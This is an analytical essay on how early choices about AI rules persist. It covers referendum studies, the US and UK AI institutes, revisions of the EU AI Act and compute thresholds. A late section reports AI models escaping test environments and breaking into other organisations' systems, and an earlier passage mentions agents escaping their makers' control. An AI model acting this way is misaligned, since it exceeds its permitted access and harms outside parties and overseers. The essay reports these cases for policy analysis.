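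By the same reasoning, bad policies can last as long as good ones. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in place, or absent, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. According to a profile from Stanford's social science institute, IRISS (*Zach Freitas-Groff*), many must also be out of line with social welfare.

### Which policies AI rules resemble

Persistence was weaker for policies that legislators can adjust by degrees, such as tax rates, than for yes-or-no policies such as the death penalty. Freitas-Groff found hints that the effect of a vote on taxes might fade away once one counts weaker versions passed later. Similarly, bills that failed in the US Congress often passed later in a weaker form. The overall pattern for congressional laws and for referendums outside the United States was similar to that in the states, but those samples were much smaller and covered fewer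 years. He didn't study federal regulations, but he guessed that they would follow roughly the same pattern, with a greater chance of a weaker version being adopted later.

The EU's compute threshold looks much more like a tax rate than like the death penalty, because negotiators can raise or lower it by any amount. Officials can also change it without a new law. AI attracts a lot of attention, and each new generation of models gives people a reason to revisit the rules. For these reasons, the exact number should be among the less persistent parts of AI policy.

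The decision whether companies that train the largest models owe any special duties is closer to a yes-or-no choice, and it could last much longer than the number used as the threshold. Obscure provisions might last too. Few voters will ever have an opinion about how a company should count the operations used to fine-tune somebody else's model, so whoever writes that rule may settle it for a long time. Attention from specialists doesn't guarantee quick revision either, as the Commission's slowness over the EU threshold shows.

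All this assumes that AI rules persist like American state laws, most of which deal with things that change far more slowly than AI. Freitas-Groff suggests that many policies last so long that technology may end their effects before politics does. A law can remain in force for a century after the problem it addressed has disappeared. He says transformative AI could cut short the effects of policies in general.

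### How many extra years of policy a vote buys

Counting policy-years is one way to account for both political persistence and technological change. A policy-year is one year in which a law is in force because its supporters won the vote. If winning raises the chance that the law is in force by 40 percentage points for ten years, it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4 policy-years on average. The calculation below adds up the yearly difference in that chance between passed and failed policies, until the world has changed so much that the law no longer matters.

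The gap starts at 100 points, and the published results put it at a little over 40 after 20, 40 and 100 years. If those later figures are rounded to 40 and the gap never widens, it must stay at 40 between years 20 and 100. The path between the vote and year 20 is uncertain. The lowest figures in the table are based on the gap falling to 40 immediately, and the highest on it staying at 100 until year 20. The middle column interpolates in a straight line from 100 points at the vote to 40 at year 20, which gives 85 points after five years.

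| The law stops mattering after | Lowest | Interpolated | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 20 years | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 100 years | 40 | 46 | 52 |

Charities that campaign for new laws have often assumed that success adds about five years of having the policy, because somebody else would have passed it before long. For a law that matters for a century, the estimate is 46 years, about nine times as large. If a law will matter for only five years, evidence about later years is irrelevant, and winning the vote adds 4.6 policy-years by the interpolated estimate, with a maximum of 5.

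Freitas-Groff's estimate is higher. He thinks passing a policy probably adds at least 100 policy-years on average, though he would accept 50 to 100 to allow for the ways a policy can stop mattering. The total in the table doesn't reach 100 because the table ends after a century. If the gap stayed at 40 percentage points, the total would reach 100 about 235 years after the vote, far beyond the period the data cover.

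Most people aren't certain how soon AI will make today's laws irrelevant. Suppose a legislator gives a 50 per cent chance that a law will matter for 5 years, a 30 per cent chance that it will matter for 20 and a 20 per cent chance that it will matter for 100. With the interpolated figures, the expected total is 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 46, or about 15.7 policy-years. The first five years account for only 29 per cent of that total, even though the legislator sees a 50 per cent chance that the law won't matter after them.

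A policy may matter more in some years than in others. If each of the first five years mattered ten times as much as any later year, perhaps because governments were deciding how to handle the first very capable systems, those five years would account for about 81 per cent of the policy's total value. The same evidence about persistence can therefore support either a short or a long planning horizon, depending on how soon laws stop mattering and which years matter most.

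### Effects that outlast the institution

Some economists have found effects centuries after the institution that caused them disappeared, which a count of policy-years leaves out. In the best-known study, published in 2001, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared former European colonies using the death rates of early settlers. Where Europeans died quickly, they tended to set up institutions for extracting wealth, and where they could survive, they settled and built institutions that protected their own property. Countries where fewer settlers had died tended to have more secure property rights and higher incomes at the end of the twentieth century.

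The death rates served as an "instrument", a variable that affects which kind of institution countries have but doesn't otherwise affect their incomes today. This is a demanding assumption, because a disease that killed settlers in the nineteenth century might still be making people ill and poor. In that case, some of the apparent effect of institutions would be due to disease.

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) studied a smaller area in more detail. The mita was a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 indigenous communities within a boundary to send one-seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Communities outside the boundary were exempt.

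Dell compared places on either side of this boundary, much as one can compare referendums just above and just below 50 per cent of the vote. Much of the boundary follows a steep drop in the Andes, where the land and the people also change abruptly, so Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are statistically identical on both sides. Tax and population records from just before 1573 also show no difference there. The mita lowers household consumption in recent data by around 25 per cent and raises the share of children with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points.

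The mita had ended almost two centuries earlier. Dell traces its later effects mainly to land ownership. Spanish officials restricted large estates in mita districts to keep them from competing with the state for scarce workers, and promoted communal land instead. Outside those districts, estate owners had secure property and good political connections, and they lobbied successfully for roads. After independence, Peru abolished communal land tenure without giving peasants enforceable titles, which led to confiscations and rebellions in the former mita districts. The government broke up the large estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets.

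The mita's effect passed from a labour rule to land ownership and then to roads, with each later effect outlasting its cause. This is quite different from a forgotten law that stays on the books. Spain wanted more silver, and an official in 1573 who knew that the mita would still matter in 2001 would have had little reason to think of rural roads.

### Kelly's criticism

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many findings of this kind may be statistical accidents, because neighbouring places resemble one another. If a researcher compares 100 towns in northern Italy with 100 in the south, the 200 towns may provide little more evidence than two independent observations would. Almost anything that differs between north and south will seem to predict almost anything else that does, even if the two are unrelated.

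In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing their historical variables with spatial noise, meaning random numbers generated so that nearby places get similar values. In most of the studies, the noise often explained modern outcomes better than the real historical variable did. When Kelly instead replaced the modern outcomes with noise, the historical variables still appeared to explain them, often with high statistical significance. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly developed a formal test of whether a historical variable explains outcomes better than noise with the same spatial pattern.

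Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how often unrelated values can appear related when neighbouring places resemble each other. They simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each one a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two sets of values were generated independently, but within each set nearby towns had similar values. Researchers usually judge such a relationship by its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which should exceed about 2 by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. Without any correction for location, it exceeded 2 in 38 per cent of the simulations and 4 in 8 per cent. The clustering made the variance of an average across the towns about 20 times as large, so the 250 towns contained about as much information as 12 unrelated ones.

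They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Most of the original papers reported results that would arise by chance about one time in a thousand or less. After simple controls for broad geographical trends were added, 11 of the results were no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. With a fuller correction for trends and for similarities between neighbours, only 2 of the 30 remained significant at that level, and another 2 at the 10 per cent level.

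Conley and Kelly say they aren't trying to disprove any individual study, and that a weak result in one regression needn't carry over to the rest of a paper. An insignificant result means only that the available data can't distinguish a large effect of history from none.

They cite both the colonial study and Dell's as notable examples of the literature, but Dell's design is less exposed to the criticism. Dell compares nearby places on either side of a boundary, which removes much of the difference between distant regions, and controls for location. Records from before 1573 show that the two sides started out alike. These features reduce the risk of mistaking a broad geographical trend for an effect of the mita, though neighbouring districts can still resemble each other for unrelated reasons. Dell acknowledges that the household survey has little statistical power once the controls for location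 become more flexible. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it comes from a census of schoolchildren's heights that covers about four times as many districts.

This problem should affect the referendum study less, because chance played a large part in deciding which proposals passed. An unusually rainy polling day could decide a close vote in Oregon, for example, but it has little to do with Oregon's geography or history. The proposals that narrowly passed therefore shouldn't be concentrated in places that were already different. But the study measures only whether a policy is in force, not how much good or harm it was still doing after a hundred years.

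## How AI agencies and AI companies shape later rules

Freitas-Groff could look up whether a ban or a tax was in force in a given year. It is harder to record whether an agency has lasted, because it might keep its name for decades while each new director gives it different work, or lose its name and carry on as before. An agency can also affect laws that nobody has thought of yet, because the people who write new rules often rely on an existing agency's tests, staff and advice.

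### Why the first agencies might matter most

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that governments should take great care over the first organisations they build for AI, because officials tend to turn to existing bodies and legal texts when something surprises them. That can be quicker than creating new ones, but existing bodies are hard to change. An agency designed for today's AI may therefore be the main tool available in an emergency ten years from now, and its design will make some responses easy and others very slow.

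Early choices about AI agencies matter more because people don't know how AI will develop and can't design agencies for what is coming. Stix points out that even experts disagree about how AI will develop, so nobody can say now which rules governments will need. An agency's purpose, geography and capacity are the features most likely to help or hinder governments later.

An agency's purpose is the job it does, and Stix describes four possibilities: coordinating the work of other bodies, analysing information, developing policy proposals, and investigating whether companies or governments follow the rules. An agency that analyses information can often rely on published material and whatever companies choose to share, but one that investigates may need a legal right to see internal documents. A government that had set up only an agency for analysis might have to pass a new law before it could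 investigate anyone, perhaps during an emergency.

Geography covers which countries belong to the body and where its rules apply. The founding members choose its first priorities, and Stix thinks this could give them a lasting advantage. Capacity covers staff and equipment. If officials can't test an AI system themselves, they have to rely on companies to tell them what is technically possible, and the companies can shape the rules in their own interest.

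The most doubtful step is the claim that new bodies are hard to change. Stix cites a study of the International Labour Organization, which had great trouble reforming its procedures in the 1990s, but it was more than seventy years old by then. Stix also mentions that several governments tried to appoint commissioners to speak for future generations, and that most of these efforts soon failed. Among US federal agencies, the risk of closure was highest about five years after founding. New bodies may be easy to weaken or close at first and hard to change only if they survive.

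### The US institute

The American government's AI testing body has had three names in three years. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in the same week that President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk. The latest name follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*.

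The table compares the center's current mandate, as given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, with the founding announcement, a summary from the same month in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and news reports.

| | At founding | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
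| Host | NIST | NIST, with informal reporting to a White House office |
| Work at home | Standards and tests for safety and security, authentication of AI-generated content, reducing algorithmic discrimination | Voluntary standards, and tests for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Coordinating with similar institutes in allied countries | Assessing rivals' systems, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, securing US dominance of standards |
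| Head | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director | The director of NIST, in an acting role |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The center kept its host, its testing of dangerous capabilities and its dependence on companies' goodwill. Its international work changed most. In 2024 the Department of Commerce was planning a worldwide network of safety institutes, with a meeting near San Francisco. Two years later, the center's job included protecting American companies from other governments' rules. Thelen uses the term "conversion" for this kind of change, in which an existing institution is turned to new purposes.

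People disagreed at the time about how much the 2025 change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as a continuation of the core mission under a new name, and FedScoop also thought the center's main role looked much the same. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and international competition. Both readings hold up fairly well, since tests for biological weapons were still in the mandate in late 2026, but the work on discrimination and cooperation with allies was gone or reversed.

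Stix's first claim, that governments reach for what they already have, does well here. An administration that disliked the institute's original purpose could have closed it and started again, but gave it new work. In autumn 2026, amid reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control, the White House drew the center closer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). (President Trump also set up something new, a Super Intelligence Force, so the existing body wasn't the government's only response.)

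The claim that bodies are hard to change has less support. One cabinet secretary changed the institute's purpose within 20 months of its founding. This was probably possible because Congress had never written that purpose into law, so the department, which had set up the institute on its own authority, could also change it on its own authority. A draft federal bill would write the center's purpose into law.

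Money and staff have been a tighter constraint. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director arrived in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center also stopped publishing its safety reports, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In this condition, the center couldn't quickly become an investigator even if the president wanted it to.

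In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance. Stix might say that a weak agency had left the administration with few other options. But an administration that preferred self-policing would have had little reason to build a strong agency, so that preference could explain both the agency's small budget and the pact.

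### The UK institute

The British institute began in the same month with a similar job, which makes it a useful comparison. It grew out of a government taskforce with a £100 million budget, and its early staff included senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its purpose was to test advanced models, do safety research and share what it learned. The government said the institute was not a regulator, and the institute relied on companies to provide their models voluntarily.

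In February 2025, British ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name. They gave it a team to study criminal misuse and said it would not focus on freedom of speech. Both governments turned from safety to security within a few months, so the cause was probably a wider political change, and the wording of the original mandates did little to prevent the turn.

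After that the two bodies diverged. The British institute kept a budget of roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison, and went on testing leading American models and publishing the results. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. A minister who wanted to regulate such models would have a team that already knew how to test them. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that an agency's usefulness in ten years depends more on its budget and staff than on its mission statement.

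### One international body or many

A government can redirect its own national agency, but changing an international body usually requires many governments to agree, so a mistake in its design could last much longer. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to judge whether one organisation or many overlapping ones would handle AI better.

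A central body has more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch from ozone-damaging chemicals to hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment to address this. One body is also cheaper to work with than ten, especially for governments and campaign groups that can't afford to send experts to every meeting.

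Central international bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while in the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. A strict treaty may also keep out the countries that matter most, and one loose enough to attract them may achieve little. Cihon and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for AI, because a few powerful states lead its development and have resisted international rules on other security matters such as landmines.

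Cihon and colleagues worry most that governments will set up a badly designed central body and then be unable to replace it, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". Such a body might fail publicly and discredit later proposals, or it might survive without achieving anything and prevent a better one from being created.

Suppose, for illustration, that each body has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If one body handles everything, there is a 20 per cent chance that everything fails. If five bodies divide the work and fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 67 per cent. Many bodies are therefore safer if the others can cover for one that fails. A single strong body may be safer if one failure is enough to cause disaster, for instance if a company could avoid every rule by moving to the one country whose regulator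 had failed.

Separate AI bodies may not fail independently, because negotiators copy earlier treaties. The Kyoto Protocol took its system of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken it from a convention on air pollution, and most countries still use targets and timetables in their climate pledges under the Paris Agreement. If five AI bodies all used the first one's definitions, they could share its mistakes. Early choices can therefore spread even when no single organisation is in charge.

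When international bodies have overlapping remits, governments can also move a dispute to the one where they expect to win. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade conference to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite objections from poorer countries. But campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines also moved to a new forum, and got a treaty banning the mines.

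Separate arrangements can merge later, as the trade treaties that became the WTO did, though that took decades. Cihon and colleagues recommended deciding whether to create a central body only after watching whether the bodies already dealing with AI were starting to coordinate. Waiting keeps that choice open, but the faster AI advances, the more companies and powerful states can establish their own practices in the meantime.

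### Countries that arrive late

Rules made by a few countries may end up applying to many others. According to Stix, a country can feel forced to join an international body that doesn't suit it, because it would otherwise be a complete outsider.

Iluobe and Selvan (*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, 2026) think this is happening to Africa. They read 35 speeches and official statements from ten African countries and the African Union, and the published AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy presented AI as a route to economic development. The documents mostly discussed present risks, such as disinformation and loss of privacy, and hardly mentioned the concentration of power or dependence on foreign technology. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

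Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency", in which African countries use AI under rules and tests that people elsewhere designed for their own conditions. They cite findings that safety tests from richer countries don't work reliably in African settings, partly because of the number of languages. For example, a model could pass a safety test in English but still give dangerous answers in Hausa.

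Their documents show what governments talk about, but they don't show that latecomers can't change the rules. The American institute's history gives some reason to doubt that claim. A country that joined the network in 2024 to influence its American founder would have seen that founder change direction within about a year, for reasons unrelated to the network. The disadvantage of joining late is more likely to last where rules are built into things that are expensive to replace, such as data centres or technical standards that manufacturers have already adopted in their products. Latecomers also need people who understand the subject. A government that trains none now will find it hard to take part in ten years, even if every member of the network would welcome it.

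### AI companies as political actors

Companies also shape later rules, and they may grow much faster than agencies. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a race between policymakers learning how to regulate AI and an industry learning how to stop them.

Callander assumes that people discover most of a new technology's harms only by using it widely. Policymakers must therefore let the industry grow to learn which rules would be best. But as the industry grows, it gains employees, money and a public that likes its products, which it can use to help or harm politicians at elections. By the time policymakers know which rules would be best, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

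Officials may need to identify the right rule before the industry becomes powerful enough to block it. Suppose they will be able to identify it once the industry's yearly sales reach $800 billion, but the industry will be able to block any rule it dislikes once sales reach $500 billion. Halving the industry's growth rate would delay both points, but the industry would still be able to block the rule before officials could identify it. Officials would have time to pass the rule if better testing let them identify it at $400 billion, or if the industry couldn't block it until sales reached $1 trillion.

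Callander's main remedies aim to make it harder for companies to turn success in the market into political power. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency, either a new one or one they choose in advance so that companies can't shop around for a friendlier regulator. They could also keep different sources of influence in separate firms. If the companies with the most money aren't the ones with the most employees and the most popular products, neither group can dominate politics as easily.

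The argument also covers which technology wins. The first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer threatens them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers expect this, so they copy the leaders' approach and try to do it better. Better approaches may then never get a proper trial. In Arthur's model, early adopters give a technology its lead by improving it, so society gets something in return for lock-in, but Callander thinks lock-in through lobbying is pure waste.

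Legal standards can favour one kind of technology. The EU's training-compute threshold, for example, favours models that do more of their computation while answering. The negotiators may have had the models of 2023 in mind, so this advantage need not be the result of lobbying. But the threshold only adds duties for some models, whereas lock-in would require standards strict enough to keep newcomers from trying another approach. Even then, a newcomer could try it in a country with different standards.

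Callander's conclusions would be weaker if any of several assumptions failed. Officials might learn about many harms from laboratory tests before the industry grew large, as the British institute tries to do with cyberattacks. The public might turn against AI as it spread, leaving a bigger industry with less influence. Or the companies might want different things and lobby against each other. Callander hopes they will, partly because rivals would then reveal useful information to policymakers. But Callander and Li found earlier that more competition between companies makes it harder to get information about harms from them, so splitting up the industry could leave policymakers knowing less about those harms.

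The chapter's only evidence of political power comes from cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections. Their example shows how quickly a new industry can start spending on politics, but not that the spending locked in anyone's technology. By August 2026 OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the American testing center more money and support, but its motive is unclear. It may have wanted competent oversight, or it may have wanted the main tests to come from a body whose official role is to be the industry's first point of contact in government. A larger budget would help the center in either case, but it could also strengthen the companies' influence over it.

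### Promises a company can withdraw

AI companies also make rules for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly dangerous models. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary measures in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

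In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause AI development unilaterally. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do safety research or influence the industry. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards required more than one company could do alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

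Critics reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023. They argue that a promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, which is when the company will find reasons to withdraw it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as part of their case.

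The two sides disagree partly about what a pause would have achieved. If rivals would have filled the gap within weeks, a pause would have set Anthropic back a great deal and given the world very little extra time. If it would have alarmed governments or pressured other companies to stop, it could have done far more good than the delay alone. No leading company is known to have tried this. Even someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning has to conclude that its original promise was a poor guide to what it would do, and that similar promises from its competitors probably are too.

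The commitment to pause lasted 29 months, whereas most of the narrowly passed state policies in Freitas-Groff's study were still in force a century later. One broken promise can't show how long such commitments usually last, but there is good reason to expect them to be fragile. A company's leaders can withdraw its promise whenever they choose, and they have the strongest reason to do so when keeping it starts to work against the company's interests. Repealing a law takes a majority of legislators or voters, many of whom may have stopped paying attention to it.

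## What survived when AI laws were revised

Revising a law is a useful test of path dependence because lawmakers can change any part of it. If early choices constrain later ones, the basic structure of an AI law should survive changes of government and opinion, even if its details change. There have been two important tests so far. President Trump revoked the first American rules for large AI models in January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden issued them. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before many of its main duties were due to take effect.

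### From the 2021 proposal to the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and took its approach from product-safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems into risk levels by intended use. It would ban four practices, including social scoring by public authorities. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing counted as high-risk, and their makers would have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure a person could oversee the system. Chatbots would have lighter transparency duties, and most other systems would have none.

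The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify them by. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the gap became hard to ignore. Even so, France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that companies should regulate such models themselves through codes of conduct. The next month, the negotiators agreed on binding rules, but they added them in a separate chapter rather than rebuilding the law around models, which was layering in Thelen's terms. The chapter used the compute threshold as a trigger and made the Commission, not national authorities, the regulator. The final Act kept the eight areas of high-risk use from the 2021 proposal.

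The high-risk duties are the oldest part of the EU's AI Act and have been central to it since 2021, but they have been the slowest to take effect. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that companies have had duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines a year later. Many of the high-risk duties were due to start on the same day as those powers, but the EU postponed them a week beforehand.

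### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators expected a deal in April but took longer because they disagreed about how the Act should apply to products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In the preamble to the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that the technical standards companies needed were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance.

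| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must support it, with no required level |
| Machinery | Directly under the high-risk rules | Under machinery law, which must adopt matching requirements |
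| Banned practices | Eight | Nine, with the addition of AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| Levels of risk | Four | Four |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers over those models | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, with wider powers over systems built on the models |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |

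The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplification that kept the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Some of them do reduce companies' work. Medium-sized firms get concessions previously limited to small ones, and by August 2027 the Commission must identify high-risk duties that only repeat what a product-safety law already requires.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and many companies still face those requirements. A firm that sells hiring software will have to meet nearly the same duties in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. A manufacturer of industrial machines has benefited more. Both views are therefore partly right, and the Act's structure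 survived on either view.

The high-risk category may have survived simply because most lawmakers still liked it. But it also seems to be getting harder to remove, because other rules are starting to depend on it. When lawmakers took machinery out of most of the Act, they told the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. They also created a list of codes that classifies testing bodies by the kinds of high-risk AI system they can assess. Anyone who wanted to abolish the category would now have to deal with these rules too, even though its main duties have not yet applied to anyone.

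The delay could have lasting effects because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The Omnibus confirmed that this exemption covers new copies of the same model. A company that first sells a program for screening job applicants in November 2027 could still be selling that version in 2035 without meeting the high-risk duties, while a rival that entered the market in January 2028 would have to meet all of them. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for the exemption. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last long, but it gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

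A surviving structure can also allow a lot of change within it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the Act is less stable than it looks because it is a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning. The Omnibus expanded this experimentation by extending the schemes in which companies test AI systems under official supervision.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion to the Act, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, but later withdrew it. Some politicians now want to revive the idea (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The directive had never become law, so no company had adapted to it and no agency had the job of enforcing it. This fits the finding from American referendums that adopting a policy makes it much more likely to exist later, though one case is weak support.

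### AI models that escape during testing

In July 2026, the month the Omnibus became law, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

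The AI Act may not apply to any of this. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but these companies had intended their tests to stay inside a closed environment. The Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but not the exemption. Parliament voted on the text in June, before OpenAI's disclosure.

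Some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it would assess each incident separately, and that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this wasn't enough for legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption covers models that escape.

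Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. On this reading, much depends on whether a company's staff were already using the model for ordinary work, since tests before that point would still be exempt. Another argument relies on the Act's preamble, which excludes purely internal models only if their use doesn't affect people's rights. Breaking into somebody else's computers could well affect those rights. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal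 research.

The problem goes back to 2021, when the Commission chose product-safety law as its model. Such law applies once a product reaches the market, because that is usually when it can start to hurt people. But an AI agent can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. Lawmakers could have focused on developers instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York regulate the companies that develop the largest models and require them to explain publicly how they make decisions about using those models internally. The problem with the Act is better evidence of path dependence than the survival of its text, because an early choice caused a problem years later that a different choice might have avoided. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the American laws came later, when the risks of internal use were better known.

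The AI Office has started with requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027 and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that fines are the most the office can impose and that it can't keep a model off the European market. The Act does let the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the penalty for refusing is also a fine.

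If the Commission's reading prevails, officials will have extended a product law to cover laboratory accidents, a kind of conversion. If it fails, the exemption will drift as more of the danger comes from unreleased models, and closing the gap will take new legislation. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, even with a fixed deadline.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

In the United States, the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute remained in use after President Biden's executive order, which had introduced it, was revoked. The order required the Department of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and the threshold was to apply only until the department had done so. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished its own rule.

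California's legislature had already used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and used it again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York and Illinois followed. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, with the same figure.

| Text | Operations | Other conditions | Status |
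|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Companies can argue that a model is safe enough, and the Commission can add smaller models | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | More duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force |
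| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | More duties for large developers | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | More duties for large developers | Awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million, with more duties above $500 million | Draft |

The three state laws and the federal draft all use the executive order's figure of 10^26. Lawmakers may have copied it, or each may have found it sensible. Some agreement is likely by chance because legislators like powers of ten, but if each had picked at random from 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, all four would have matched the order about one time in 81. That low probability doesn't show that they copied the figure, because lawmakers don't pick at random, and a good reason for choosing 10^26 could have persuaded all of them separately.

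In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 made sense because it was just above the largest models then known, so it would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. By 2026 the largest models had passed 10^26, and the same reasoning would have led to a higher number. A lawmaker could still have wanted 10^26 for a different reason, for instance because it covered the few leading companies.

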